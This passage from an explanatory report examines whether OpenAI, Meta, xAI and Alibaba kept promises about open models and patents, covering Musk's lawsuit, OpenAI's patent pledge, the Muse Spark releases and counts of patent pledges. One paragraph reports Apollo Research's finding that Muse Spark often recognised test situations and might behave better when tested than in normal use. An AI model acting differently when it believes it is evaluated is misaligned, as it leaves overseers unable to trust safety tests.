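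OpenAI followed gpt-oss in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that sort online content according to rules the user writes. The same month, a revised agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft stated that OpenAI could now release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, so Microsoft evidently had some say over such releases before then. Readers of the founding documents would not have known that a commercial partner's contract could also limit what OpenAI shared.

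OpenAI has therefore narrowed its founding promise. It still releases some models and research, but it has replaced the commitment in its certificate and withholds the work that earns the most money. Anyone who downloaded GPT-2, Whisper or gpt-oss can keep using it under its licence.

### The claims in Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court on 29 February 2024, alleging a "founding agreement" under which OpenAI would remain a non-profit and keep its technology open unless safety required otherwise. He withdrew the suit in June, the day before a hearing on whether it stated a valid claim, and filed a broader one in federal court on 5 August.

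The federal lawsuit eventually contained 26 claims against OpenAI and its leaders. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed about half of them early on, including those for racketeering and false advertising. The claims most relevant to the founding promise ended as follows.

| Claim | What Musk had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of express contract | A definite agreement with OpenAI | Judge dismissed it |
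| Breach of implied contract | An agreement shown by conduct | Musk dropped it in October 2025 |
| Fraud | A false promise on which he relied | Musk dropped it in April 2026 |
| Breach of charitable trust | Gifts for a particular charitable purpose, and their misuse | Filed too late |
| Unjust enrichment | That the defendants unfairly kept a benefit he had given | Filed too late |

The contract claims had the same weakness as most pledges, since there was no signed agreement. The fraud claim depended mainly on messages from September 2017, in which Altman wrote that he was enthusiastic about the non-profit structure and an intermediary reported that Brockman wanted to continue with it. According to OpenAI's filing, the judge called it a "toss-up" whether these were legally binding promises, but let the claim proceed at that stage.

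The remaining claim was that Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* puts the donations at about $38 million and the damages he sought at about $134 billion. In Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said Altman had accepted the money knowing it had to benefit the public rather than himself.

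### Did the donations have conditions?

When OpenAI asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, it argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts.

Musk had given most of the money to OpenAI indirectly, through donor-advised funds and an organisation that collected donations for OpenAI in its early days. A donor-advised fund takes ownership of a gift, so the donor is entitled to an immediate tax deduction but can then only advise the fund on where to send the money. In OpenAI's view, Musk had given up any legal interest in the money before OpenAI received it.

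OpenAI next distinguished a gift for a specific purpose from a gift to a charity's general funds. It argued that only the first creates the kind of trust Musk relied on, and that he had pointed to no restriction beyond OpenAI's public statements of its mission. Every donor gives on the understanding that the charity will follow its founding documents. If that understanding were enough to let donors sue, any donor could take a charity to court over how it interpreted its mission.

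Finally, OpenAI argued that under California law a donor can enforce a charitable trust only if the donor kept some right to the property. It contrasted Musk with a foundation that gave money to the University of California, Los Angeles. That foundation had a contract that sent the money elsewhere if the recipient did not meet its conditions, and a court let it sue. Musk had no such contract and had told the court that he claimed no right to get the money back.

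These are serious obstacles for a donor, but they would not free OpenAI from its certificate. OpenAI itself cited a California ruling that all the assets of a purely charitable corporation are held in trust for the purposes in its founding articles. The dispute was largely about who could enforce those purposes. Musk had applied for permission to sue on behalf of the state, but the authorities refused. The California Attorney General (2025), who is primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts, instead negotiated conditions for OpenAI's restructuring.

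Gonzalez Rogers let the charitable-trust and unjust-enrichment claims go to trial. OpenAI's lawyers repeated to the jury that the donations had "no strings attached" and said the company had restructured because it needed money to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026).

### Why Musk lost

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Nine jurors served in an advisory role, so the judge could accept or reject their findings. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, they found that Musk had sued too late, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft.

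The time limit for a claim usually starts when the claimant knows, or reasonably should know, the facts behind it. Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of the for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and Musk asked him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. Microsoft's investment became public that July, more than five years before the federal lawsuit. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat, Vowing to Appeal the Ruling*, the finding was that Musk knew or should have known about the shift years before he sued.

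The jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether the donations had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken one, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On 26 May, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the trial on his antitrust claims. No appeal ruling is known. If Musk wins on timing, the questions about trusts and donations will still have to be decided.

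### What remains undecided about founding promises

The verdict protects OpenAI from Musk's two claims, but it gives other companies little guidance on whether a founding promise binds them. A ruling in Musk's favour might not have made OpenAI more open, because it could have remained a pure non-profit and still kept its models secret. By 2026 the case was about turning a charity into a business, and Musk was seeking money, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the for-profit structure.

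It is an open question whether "seek to open source" created a legal duty. A court might read the sentence as an aspiration, given its qualifiers. Or it might find that the directors had to consider openness in good faith and could not abandon it merely because secrecy was more profitable. GPT-4 would be a useful test of the second reading, since OpenAI gave the competitive landscape as one reason for withholding details about the model.

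The 2020 amendment also left it unclear whether OpenAI's original purposes still apply to money donated before the change. OpenAI had irrevocably dedicated its property to those purposes, which included open-sourcing. Suppose a donor gave $1 million in 2017 and OpenAI spent it on research that it later used in a closed model. The donor could argue that the old purposes still applied to that money. OpenAI could reply that its certificate had always allowed amendment under Delaware law and that its core purpose of benefiting the public had not changed. No judge has ruled on the question.

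Time limits on lawsuits make it especially hard to enforce a promise that a company abandons gradually. OpenAI warned in 2018 that it would publish less, held back GPT-2 in 2019, changed its certificate and closed GPT-3 in 2020, and withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI would have answered a lawsuit in 2019 by saying that it was being careful and would soon publish GPT-2, which it did. Someone who waited until August 2024 to sue over GPT-3 would have missed a three-year limit by more than a year. When a promise is vague, it is harder to know when the company has broken it, and a claimant who waits to be certain may lose the right to sue.

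### A promise to use patents defensively

The 2015 announcement also promised to share any patents with the world. OpenAI had few or none for years, but by August 2024 it had started building a portfolio. According to *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, all of OpenAI's published applications were American and nine had already become patents, some within nine or ten months of filing. Getting a patent that quickly costs extra and may shorten its term. The IPKat speculated that OpenAI wanted to enforce the patents or use them in licensing negotiations.

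Two months later OpenAI published a short statement on its website. The current page, OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), carries a date in February 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) dates the pledge to 11 October 2024. The company wrote, "We pledge to only use our patents defensively", and limited this to parties that do none of the following:

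- threaten OpenAI with a claim or assert one against it;
- start a proceeding against it;
- help someone else to do either;
- engage in activities that "harm us or our users".

The pledge is narrower than OpenAI's 2015 promise to share its patents with the world unconditionally. OpenAI now commits only to not enforcing its patents against people who don't act against it.

The conditions in OpenAI's pledge are defensive termination clauses, but much broader than usual. IBM could end its 2005 pledge only for companies that asserted intellectual property rights against open-source software. Tesla's definition of good faith is demanding, but it also mostly concerns intellectual property. OpenAI did not limit the word "claim" to patents, or even to intellectual property. Under a literal reading, a newspaper that sued OpenAI for copying articles would lose protection, and a customer who sued over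 a bill might too.

"Harm" is even vaguer. A competitor that wins OpenAI's customers harms it in the everyday sense, and so does a researcher who publishes an embarrassing security flaw. A judge would probably read the word more narrowly, because otherwise the pledge would exclude the companies most likely to need it. But a company has to decide whether to use a patented method before any judge has interpreted the condition. The patent law firm MBHB concluded in *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) that the exceptions make the statement "less of a promise than it seems".

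According to Bloomberg Law, lawyers suggested that OpenAI was preparing for lawsuits from competitors and from companies that buy patents mainly to sue. Its patents would help against competitors, because it could countersue, but would be of little use against a company that sells no products and so infringes nobody's patents.

The pledge also does not affect OpenAI's other rights. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, pointed out that copyright and trade secrets protect ChatGPT's source code and that OpenAI can still enforce its terms of service as contracts (Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*). These protections matter more than patents for a closed model, because permission to use every method OpenAI has patented does not give a developer the weights of GPT-4.

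### How the pledge would fare after the Moderna ruling

In *OpenAI's patent pledge*, Lenarczyk and Aboy (2025) examined the pledge's scope, whether OpenAI can revoke it, and how its conditions would work in practice. They drew on the London judgment on Moderna's COVID-19 patents, which they describe as the first judicial analysis of how to interpret and enforce such pledges. They found that the pledge is harder to enforce, and harder for others to rely on, because its conditions on behaviour are broad and it states no duration. They argue that this gives OpenAI flexibility but reduces some of the trust of companies that might use its technology.

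The two pledges differ in ways that sometimes help OpenAI's users and sometimes hurt them.

| Feature | Moderna, 2020 | OpenAI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Makers of COVID-19 vaccines | Anyone who meets the conditions on behaviour |
| Period | While the pandemic continued | None stated |
| Described as irrevocable | No | No |
| Warning that the statement is not a promise | Yes | No |
| Main uncertainty | When the pandemic ended | What counts as a claim or as harm |

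Under Mr Justice Richards's reasoning, OpenAI's statement would probably count as consent to use its patents. Users would be protected for what they did while the pledge stood, provided they met its conditions. If OpenAI withdrew the pledge, however, a company without a contract could be infringing the next day.

Users would have a better chance than Pfizer of showing that OpenAI meant to be bound, because OpenAI wrote "we pledge" and did not list the pledge among its forward-looking statements. But users would still have to show that they accepted an offer and gave something in return. A company that was already using the technology and had never thought of suing OpenAI would struggle to show either. A company would have the strongest case if it had given up a real claim against OpenAI to keep the pledge's protection.

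Even that company could fail to enforce the pledge as a contract because "harm" is vague. In Moderna's case, the undefined end of the pandemic counted against finding a contract. OpenAI's users can also lose protection through their own conduct without knowing it. OpenAI did not specify whether it could then claim for use before the protection ended, as Tesla expressly can. It probably would try, because a counterclaim covering only the few days since a lawsuit began would be a poor defence.

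An English ruling does not directly apply to American patents, the only kind The IPKat found when it examined OpenAI's published filings. An American judge could treat the pledge as a licence, or apply estoppel if the user had relied on it. Either approach might protect a start-up that chose a patented method because of the pledge and kept a record of its decision. A licence would be better for the start-up because it would normally survive a sale of the patents, and OpenAI has not promised to make a buyer honour the pledge.

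## Promised model weights: Meta, xAI and Alibaba

OpenAI sold access to its best models and published weaker ones. Meta, xAI and Alibaba gave away much stronger models, and many developers came to expect the next one to be a free download. In spring 2026, Meta and Alibaba kept their strongest models closed. In August, each promised to publish a particular model. Alibaba did so after about ten days and Meta after about nine weeks. xAI had promised in August 2025 to publish Grok 3 in about six months, but still had not done so a year after the promise.

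### Zuckerberg's case for open models

On 23 July 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published the weights of its Llama 3.1 models, the largest of which had 405 billion parameters. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an open letter that developers wanted models they could adapt and run without sending their data to another company. He also wrote that Meta wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's AI, as its apps already depended on Apple's rules for the iPhone. He thought open models would be safer because more people could examine them. Giving Llama away cost Meta little, he argued, because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

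Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was committed to open-source AI, but he did not promise to publish any particular future model. In an interview that April, he had said that Meta would stop publishing models if one became so capable that releasing it seemed irresponsible. People who downloaded Llama 3.1 had a licence to use that model but no claim to later ones.

The Llama licence was also less open than the letter suggested. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and products based on the model had to display "Built with Llama". The user limit affected only a handful of very large companies.

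A year later Meta was in a weaker position. Kahn (2026) recalled in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that critics had widely panned Llama 4 after its release in April 2025, and that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions of the model to raise its test scores. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work.

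On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published another letter, about AI more capable than people. He still wanted to share the benefits widely, but wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because such systems would raise new safety concerns. He told investors the same day that Meta had never published everything and had to consider whether sharing some models would mainly help competitors. Like OpenAI's 2018 Charter, the letter gave safety as the reason for sharing less and did not mention competition.

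### Muse Spark stays closed

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's new laboratory, on 8 April 2026 but did not release the weights. People could use the model through Meta's apps, and Meta offered selected partners a private preview that let them connect it to their software. Kahn pointed out that these limits made Muse Spark even harder for outside developers to use than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

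Meta also said in its announcement that it hoped to open-source future versions of Muse Spark. Zuckerberg was firmer, writing on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). But he didn't say when they would be released or how capable they would be, so Meta could keep his promise by publishing a small one.

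On 9 July Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to developers for a fee. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta had never before charged businesses for access to one of its AI models. Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $4.25 per million output tokens, which Zuckerberg put at about a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. Because Meta was now selling access to models, Zuckerberg's main commercial argument from 2024 no longer fully applied.

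### The promise to publish Muse Spark 1.2

A month later Meta partly reversed course. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a personal computer, and said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) described version 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market. The new promise was much easier to check than the one from April, because Meta had named a model that already existed.

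Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with the release. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), he warned against letting a few people, companies or governments control advanced AI and argued that it should be widely distributed.

By the time Meta kept the promise, version 1.2 was no longer its best model.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
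|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Kept them closed |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kept them closed and sold access |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Published them |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Kept them closed, with no decision on later release |
| By mid-October | Muse Wonder | Kept them closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, based on version 1.2 | Published them |

Wang called version 1.3 Meta's biggest improvement so far and ranked it ahead of any Chinese model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish version 1.3 but still planned to publish version 1.2.

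Meta released the weights on 15 October, 66 days after promising them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of which are active at a time. Muse Spark Open was the promised model with additional safety training and a new name, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced it under the old version number.

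Meta therefore kept its August promise. Nine weeks stretches the meaning of "within weeks", but Meta had set no date. Developers who had hoped for Meta's best model got less than the promise suggested, because Meta had released two stronger ones in the meantime. However, Meta had promised version 1.2 without saying that it would still be the best.

The released model has open weights, but its licence is too restrictive to count as open source, so whether the terms matched the promise depends on whether Meta promised open source or only open weights. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported both that Muse Spark 1.2 would "go open source" and that Wang had spoken of an open-weight version.

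### The two Muse licences

Meta published Glimmer under the permissive Apache licence, which Elastic had used for Elasticsearch until 2021. Users have to pass on the licence and existing notices, and mark the files they changed. The licence also grants rights to contributors' patents, but these end for anyone who sues over patents in the work. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the licence as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

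Meta wrote a new licence for Muse Spark Open with what it calls "limited commercial terms". The table compares the licence's main conditions, as reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026), with those for Glimmer and Llama 3.1.

| | Llama 3.1 (2024) | Muse Glimmer (Apache) | Muse Spark Open (Muse Model License) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a separate agreement | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Nobody | Companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have had over $20 million in gross revenue in 12 months |
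| Label on products | "Built with Llama" | None | "Built with Muse Spark Open" |
| Banned uses | Those in Meta's use policy, including military ones | None | Military and critical infrastructure, among others |

The $20 million limit applies only to companies that host the model for others. A company with $200 million in revenue can adapt the model for its own staff, or include it in software it sells, without paying Meta. A hosting company with $19 million in revenue needs no agreement. If its revenue grows to $21 million, it has to negotiate one, and by then its customers may depend on the model. Meta could use that dependence to charge more, much as Vertical Networks did with the Ethernet patents, although hosting companies know about the limit from the start.

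The limit also affects many people who never deal with Meta. The weights take up 816 gigabytes when stored at one byte per parameter. Meta ran the model on two linked Apple desktop computers with a combined memory of about a terabyte, far more than most developers have at home. Most will pay a hosting company to run it, and that company's costs depend partly on any agreement with Meta.

On 16 October, *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosting companies, all charging $1.25 and $4.25 per million tokens, the same prices Meta had charged for Muse Spark 1.1 in July. Hosting companies normally compete on price, so the identical prices suggest that their agreements with Meta influenced what they charged. However, they may just have copied Meta's prices on the first day. If the prices stay the same for months, Meta's influence becomes the more likely explanation.

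The boundary between software and a hosted service may also cause disputes. Many companies sell software that customers use through a web browser. A coding assistant sold this way is software that contains the model, but it also lets customers run the model on someone else's computers. Users of HashiCorp's tools similarly worried about what counted as a competing product.

### Meta's safety reasons

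Wang said security and performance are the reasons Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

The security reason is serious because Meta, like OpenAI with GPT-3, can cut off people who misuse a service but cannot recall published weights. In April Meta reported that, in one test, Muse Spark had refused 98% of the requests that might have helped someone develop a biological weapon. But people who have the weights can train the model further, which can remove its tendency to refuse. A good score in Meta's own app is therefore weak evidence that the published weights would be safe.

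Meta had another reason for caution in April. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised test situations more often than any other model it had examined. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Meta found early evidence that this affected a small share of its tests, but decided it was no reason to delay the launch. That decision is easier to defend for a model that Meta can change or switch off than for one whose weights it has released and cannot recall.

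Meta's conduct before the October release also fits a real concern about safety. It trained Muse Spark Open further so that the model would refuse dangerous requests even without the protections in Meta's own services. It also tested the model against its safety framework and reported that the model met the thresholds for release. Like OpenAI with GPT-2, Meta withheld a model, did more safety work and then published a version.

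However, Meta released the weights before its full evaluation report was ready, so outsiders could not examine the evidence while the decision could still be reversed. Safety also does not explain why only hosting companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement, since small hosts can serve dangerous users too. Wang's other reason, "performance", sounds more like a wish to protect a competitive advantage.

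The decision on Muse Wonder is even harder to judge. Kitson noted that Meta had released no performance data on the model, so outsiders cannot tell how much more dangerous its weights would be. Kitson also contrasted the decision with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a recent podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta can reasonably argue that some models are too risky to publish, but its competitors can make the same argument.

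Safety is therefore a plausible reason for withholding the first Muse Spark and for some of the delay before October. It explains less about the licence, and Meta has not given outsiders enough information to judge whether safety was a reason in Muse Wonder's case.

### Grok and the six-month promise

On 11 March 2024, eleven days after he first sued OpenAI, Musk announced that xAI would open-source its model, Grok, that week. On 17 March xAI published the weights of Grok-1, which has 314 billion parameters, under the Apache licence. xAI had an obvious reason to keep the promise, because its owner was accusing OpenAI, a competitor, of secrecy.

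When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said the company would open-source each version of Grok once the next one was fully out. He expected Grok 3 to be stable enough within a few months for xAI to publish Grok 2. But when xAI launched Grok 4 in July, it still had not published Grok 2. On 6 August Musk wrote that the release was overdue because his staff had been busy with urgent problems, and that it would happen the following week.

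xAI published the weights on 23 August 2025, calling the model Grok 2.5. This time it used its own licence, which bars people from using the model or its output to train other general-purpose AI models. Grok-1 had no such restriction. Musk also announced that day that xAI would open-source Grok 3 in about six months.

| Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2024: open-source Grok | That week | Kept on 17 March |
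| February 2025: publish Grok 2 once Grok 3 is stable | Within a few months | Kept late, on 23 August, under a restrictive licence |
| 23 August 2025: open-source Grok 3 | About February 2026 | Lapsed |

xAI had still not published Grok 3 in August 2026, about six months after the promise fell due, and no later release is known. By Musk's general rule it should have come out even earlier, once Grok 4 had replaced it. xAI could still publish the model, and the result would then be "kept late". But Grok 3 would be far less useful to developers than it would have been in February.

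The promised release was also due in the month when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI. Oracle's purchase of Sun brought in managers with different plans, but Musk ran both xAI and SpaceX, so the change of owner is a poor excuse for missing the release.

### Musk's promise to open X's code

Musk has made similar promises about the social network X, which xAI bought in March 2025. When X was still called Twitter, it published part of the code that chooses which posts people see. In January 2026 Musk promised to publish the code of X's new recommendation system within seven days, and X did so after ten.

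In July 2026 Musk went much further and promised to open all of X's code. No complete release is known to have followed. Releasing the code would be a far larger job than uploading model weights. X's engineers would have to remove passwords and other secrets, check for code that belongs to other companies, and decide what to do about the spam-detection systems, since spammers could study them. A delay of a few months would be unsurprising.

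The word "all" makes this promise easier to test than Musk's earlier ones in one respect, because leaving out a major system would clearly narrow it. But outsiders don't have a list of X's systems, so although they might notice if the advertising code were missing, they could easily overlook the absence of an internal program they had never heard of.

### Alibaba closes its strongest models

Alibaba, the Chinese online retail and cloud computing company, built a large following among developers with its Qwen models. It published the main Qwen3 models under the Apache licence in April 2025, including one with 235 billion parameters. But even then it sold access to its top models, such as Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, and did not publish their weights.

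In March 2026, after the Qwen team's technical leader resigned, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, assured staff that the company would keep to its open-source strategy. That spring Alibaba nevertheless kept its new flagship models closed. The change was most noticeable just below the top of its range, where Alibaba had published the large model behind Qwen3.5-Plus in February but sold only access to Qwen3.6-Plus when it launched in April.

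Alibaba kept publishing smaller models, including Qwen3.6-27B, one of two models that Muse Glimmer outperformed, according to Constellation Research. It is therefore hard to say that Wu's assurance was broken, because a company that gives away its small models and sells its large ones can still claim to have an open-source strategy. Alibaba had not promised to keep publishing its larger models, and developers who expected it to do so had relied on its past behaviour.

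On 3 August 2026 Alibaba made a much more specific promise, to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, and it published them about ten days later. This was more than a return to its earlier policy, under which Alibaba had kept its Max models closed.

Alibaba kept its promise quickly and in full, but this is weak evidence that its promises survive commercial pressure. The model was already finished, and little could change in ten days to make Alibaba regret the announcement. Musk gave xAI six months, long enough for the company to change owners and priorities. Zuckerberg's 2024 commitment had no end date, and within two years Meta was charging for access to a closed model.

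### Did the companies close their models to earn money?

A company that sells access to a model loses sales if customers can run the same model elsewhere. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April and began charging developers in July, which makes sense if it had planned to sell access from the start. Alibaba kept models closed in spring 2026, soon after setting a target of more than $100 billion a year in AI and cloud computing revenue within five years.

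Both companies still needed revenue in August, however. Meta promised to publish version 1.2 only a month after it started charging for version 1.1. Constellation Research argued that Meta can afford to give models away because it earns its money from advertising, and may also rent out computing power. That explains why Meta could publish a model, but it had the same advertising income in April, when it chose not to.

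The age of a model helps to explain the difference. Suppose a model's sales halve every six months. About 77% of its lifetime sales are still to come after ten weeks, 25% after a year, and about 12% after eighteen months. A developer that waits a year before publishing the weights therefore gives up far fewer sales than one that publishes them immediately.

Muse Spark 1.2 was about ten weeks old when Meta published its weights, so by this reckoning the release could have cost Meta most of the model's remaining sales. Meta reduced that cost by having newer models to sell and by requiring larger hosting companies to make a separate agreement with it. Through that agreement, Meta could earn money from the model even when customers bought access elsewhere. Meta did not require such an agreement from companies hosting Glimmer, a small model that customers can often run on their own machines.

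Alibaba could also earn money from Qwen3.8-Max by renting out the powerful computers that customers need to run the downloaded weights. Other cloud companies can offer the same model, so Alibaba gives up some sales of access in the hope of attracting more cloud customers.

The need for revenue does not explain xAI's failure to publish Grok 3's weights. The model turned a year old in February 2026, and xAI had been selling a newer one since July 2025, so publishing the weights should have reduced xAI's revenue very little. Musk blamed the late release of Grok 2 on more urgent work. The same may have happened to Grok 3, and nobody at the company had much to lose by postponing the release again.

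### Did they reopen because they were behind?

The other common explanation is that companies publish models when they trail their rivals and need developers' support. Nolan suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and to reassure investors that it could still compete.

Trailing its rivals was not enough to make Meta release its model weights. In April, Muse Spark scored 52 on an index that combines ten tests, while the leading models from Google and OpenAI scored 57, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta kept the model closed. It also kept version 1.3 closed in September, when Wang considered it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

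Competition among open models explains the timing better. Meta's own test results, as Riley reported them, show why publishing Muse Spark Open was attractive.

| Test | Muse Spark Open | Other open models |
|---|---|---|
| JobBench (office-style tasks for AI agents) | 61.8 | Inkling 31.1; Nemotron 3 Ultra 27.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 76.4 | Kimi K3 85; GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 also higher |
| MCP-Atlas (choosing and using software tools) | 89.2 | All lower |

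Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra are American, and the three models that beat Meta's at coding are Chinese. Muse Spark 1.2 would have been one of several paid models behind the leaders if Meta had kept it closed. By publishing the weights, Meta could call it the most capable open-weight model from the United States. Wang told reporters he expected open-source AI to dominate the industry and wanted its centre to remain in the United States, according to Kitson. He also expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open.

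Alibaba faced the same competition more directly. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, and Zhipu, which makes GLM 5.3, are Chinese companies that compete with Alibaba for developers. If they offer strong models for download and Alibaba does not, developers have less reason to learn Qwen or build tools for it. This would explain why Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, although it may have had other reasons.

xAI also had good reason to seek developers' support, but an old model would not have won it much. By 2026 developers could download several newer models, and few would have chosen Grok 3. Its age therefore made the promise cheap to keep but also left xAI with little to gain from keeping it.

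The two explanations work better together than separately. Publishing a recent model attracts more developers than publishing an old one, but it also puts more revenue at risk. Meta and Alibaba published models that were still good enough to attract developers, and each had another way to earn money from them. This account fits Muse Spark 1.2 and Qwen3.8-Max, but with so few cases, other accounts could easily fit too, and neither company has published the internal discussions needed to test it.

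### Politics and European regulation

Meta also had political reasons to publish. In his August essay, Zuckerberg asked for American policy to place fewer restrictions on the data that the country's companies use for training. He also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output, which Meta had used to make Glimmer from Muse Spark. His argument that the United States should lead in open models was more persuasive because Meta had just published one and promised another. Nolan likewise thought openness would give Meta a political argument for government support.

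This may help to keep Meta's models open as long as the company wants something from Washington. Oracle had a similar reason to make its promises about MySQL, but it needed approval for a particular purchase. Zuckerberg was asking for general changes in policy, and no official had to make a decision based on his promise.

European law offers a smaller incentive. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some requirements to document how the developer made them, and Kitson suggested that Meta's strategy fits this exemption. The exemption could help with Glimmer but probably does little for Muse Spark Open, because it does not cover models that regulators consider a systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones. A licence that makes large hosting companies negotiate with Meta may also not qualify as open source under the Act.

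## How often pledges are kept: the available counts

No known study measures how often companies keep their sharing pledges. Such a study would take all the pledges made in, say, 2010 and count how many the companies still honoured five or ten years later. Researchers have instead catalogued patent pledges without following them up, studied a few software companies that changed their licences, and scored AI companies on their promises about safety. There is also no known count of promised model releases, so the records of Meta, xAI and Alibaba can't be compared with an industry average.

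### Patent pledges: a catalogue without outcomes

Contreras began collecting patent pledges in 2013. His Patent Pledge Database held more than 150 by 2015 and more than 300 by 2020. A research centre in Copenhagen took over the collection in 2025, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *University of Copenhagen Assumes Stewardship of the Patent Pledge Database*.

Each entry in the database gives the company, the date, the text of the pledge, the patents it covers and a link to the original page. Contreras also saved a PDF of every pledge in case the company moved, altered or deleted the original. But the published descriptions of the database list no field for what the company did after making the pledge.

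The compilers knew little about outcomes, as an early version on the website infojustice shows. In September 2006 IBM promised to let the public use more than 100 of its business-method patents and to open its patent applications to community review. The compilers noted beside each promise that they had no indication whether IBM had followed through.

The saved copies would make a follow-up study possible. Blackboard, which makes software for schools and universities, has two pledges in the early version, one from 2007 and one from 2010. The compilers mention a defensive termination clause only for the second, which also covers more patents. Comparing the full texts would show whether Blackboard had narrowed its promise. A researcher could do the same for every pledge in the collection, then check court records for lawsuits over the pledged patents.

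Ehrnsperger and Tietze (2019), in *Patent pledges, open IP, or patent pools?*, made the most detailed count of what pledges contain. They started with 178 entries from Contreras's list, merged entries from companies that had joined the same initiative, removed 13 that did not fit their definition and added three pledges that were not on the list. This left 60 pledges by 80 organisations. Their published dataset, a revised set of the statements Contreras had supplied, has only 48 files, partly because one document can contain several pledges.

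| Who may use the patents, and at what price | With conditions | Without conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, free | 19 | 5 |
| A defined group, free | 11 | 3 |
| Anyone, at a reasonable price | 12 | 9 |
| A defined group, at a reasonable price | 0 | 1 |

Only five of the 60 pledges were free to everyone without stated conditions. Companies limited 25 pledges to particular uses or territories and three to a fixed period. In 21 they required users not to assert patents against them, and in ten they wanted rights to the users' patents in return. Since 47 of the pledges concerned computing and telecommunications, the figures provide little evidence about pledges covering cars or medicines.

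Ehrnsperger and Tietze found only one pledge that required later owners of the patents to honour it, Google's promise not to assert certain patents against open-source software. The true number is probably higher. In a 2012 statement on the infojustice list, Microsoft said it would transfer patents essential to industry standards only to companies that accepted its commitments, and Tesla's current terms contain a similar promise. Ehrnsperger and Tietze were classifying conditions on the use of patents, so they may have left out promises about selling them.

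Their categories do not include irrevocability, and no other count of irrevocable pledges is known. They did not track revocations either, but they did mention that Toyota's 2015 offer of free fuel-cell patents ran only until the end of 2020. Toyota could have charged for the patents in 2021 without breaking its promise, so a survival study would have to separate pledges that ended on schedule from those that companies abandoned early.

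### Licence changes without a return rate

For software, the nearest thing to a count is Foster's list of about eighteen projects that companies had relicensed since 2018. Foster studied three of them in detail, and two of those, Elasticsearch and Redis, have since regained an open-source licence.

Foster selected the three cases for their forks, so the fact that two of them returned to an open licence can't be used to estimate how often projects return. There is no known count of how many of the other fifteen or so projects did. The overall rate could be anywhere from about 11% (2 in 18) if none of them did to about 94% (17 in 18) if all of them did.

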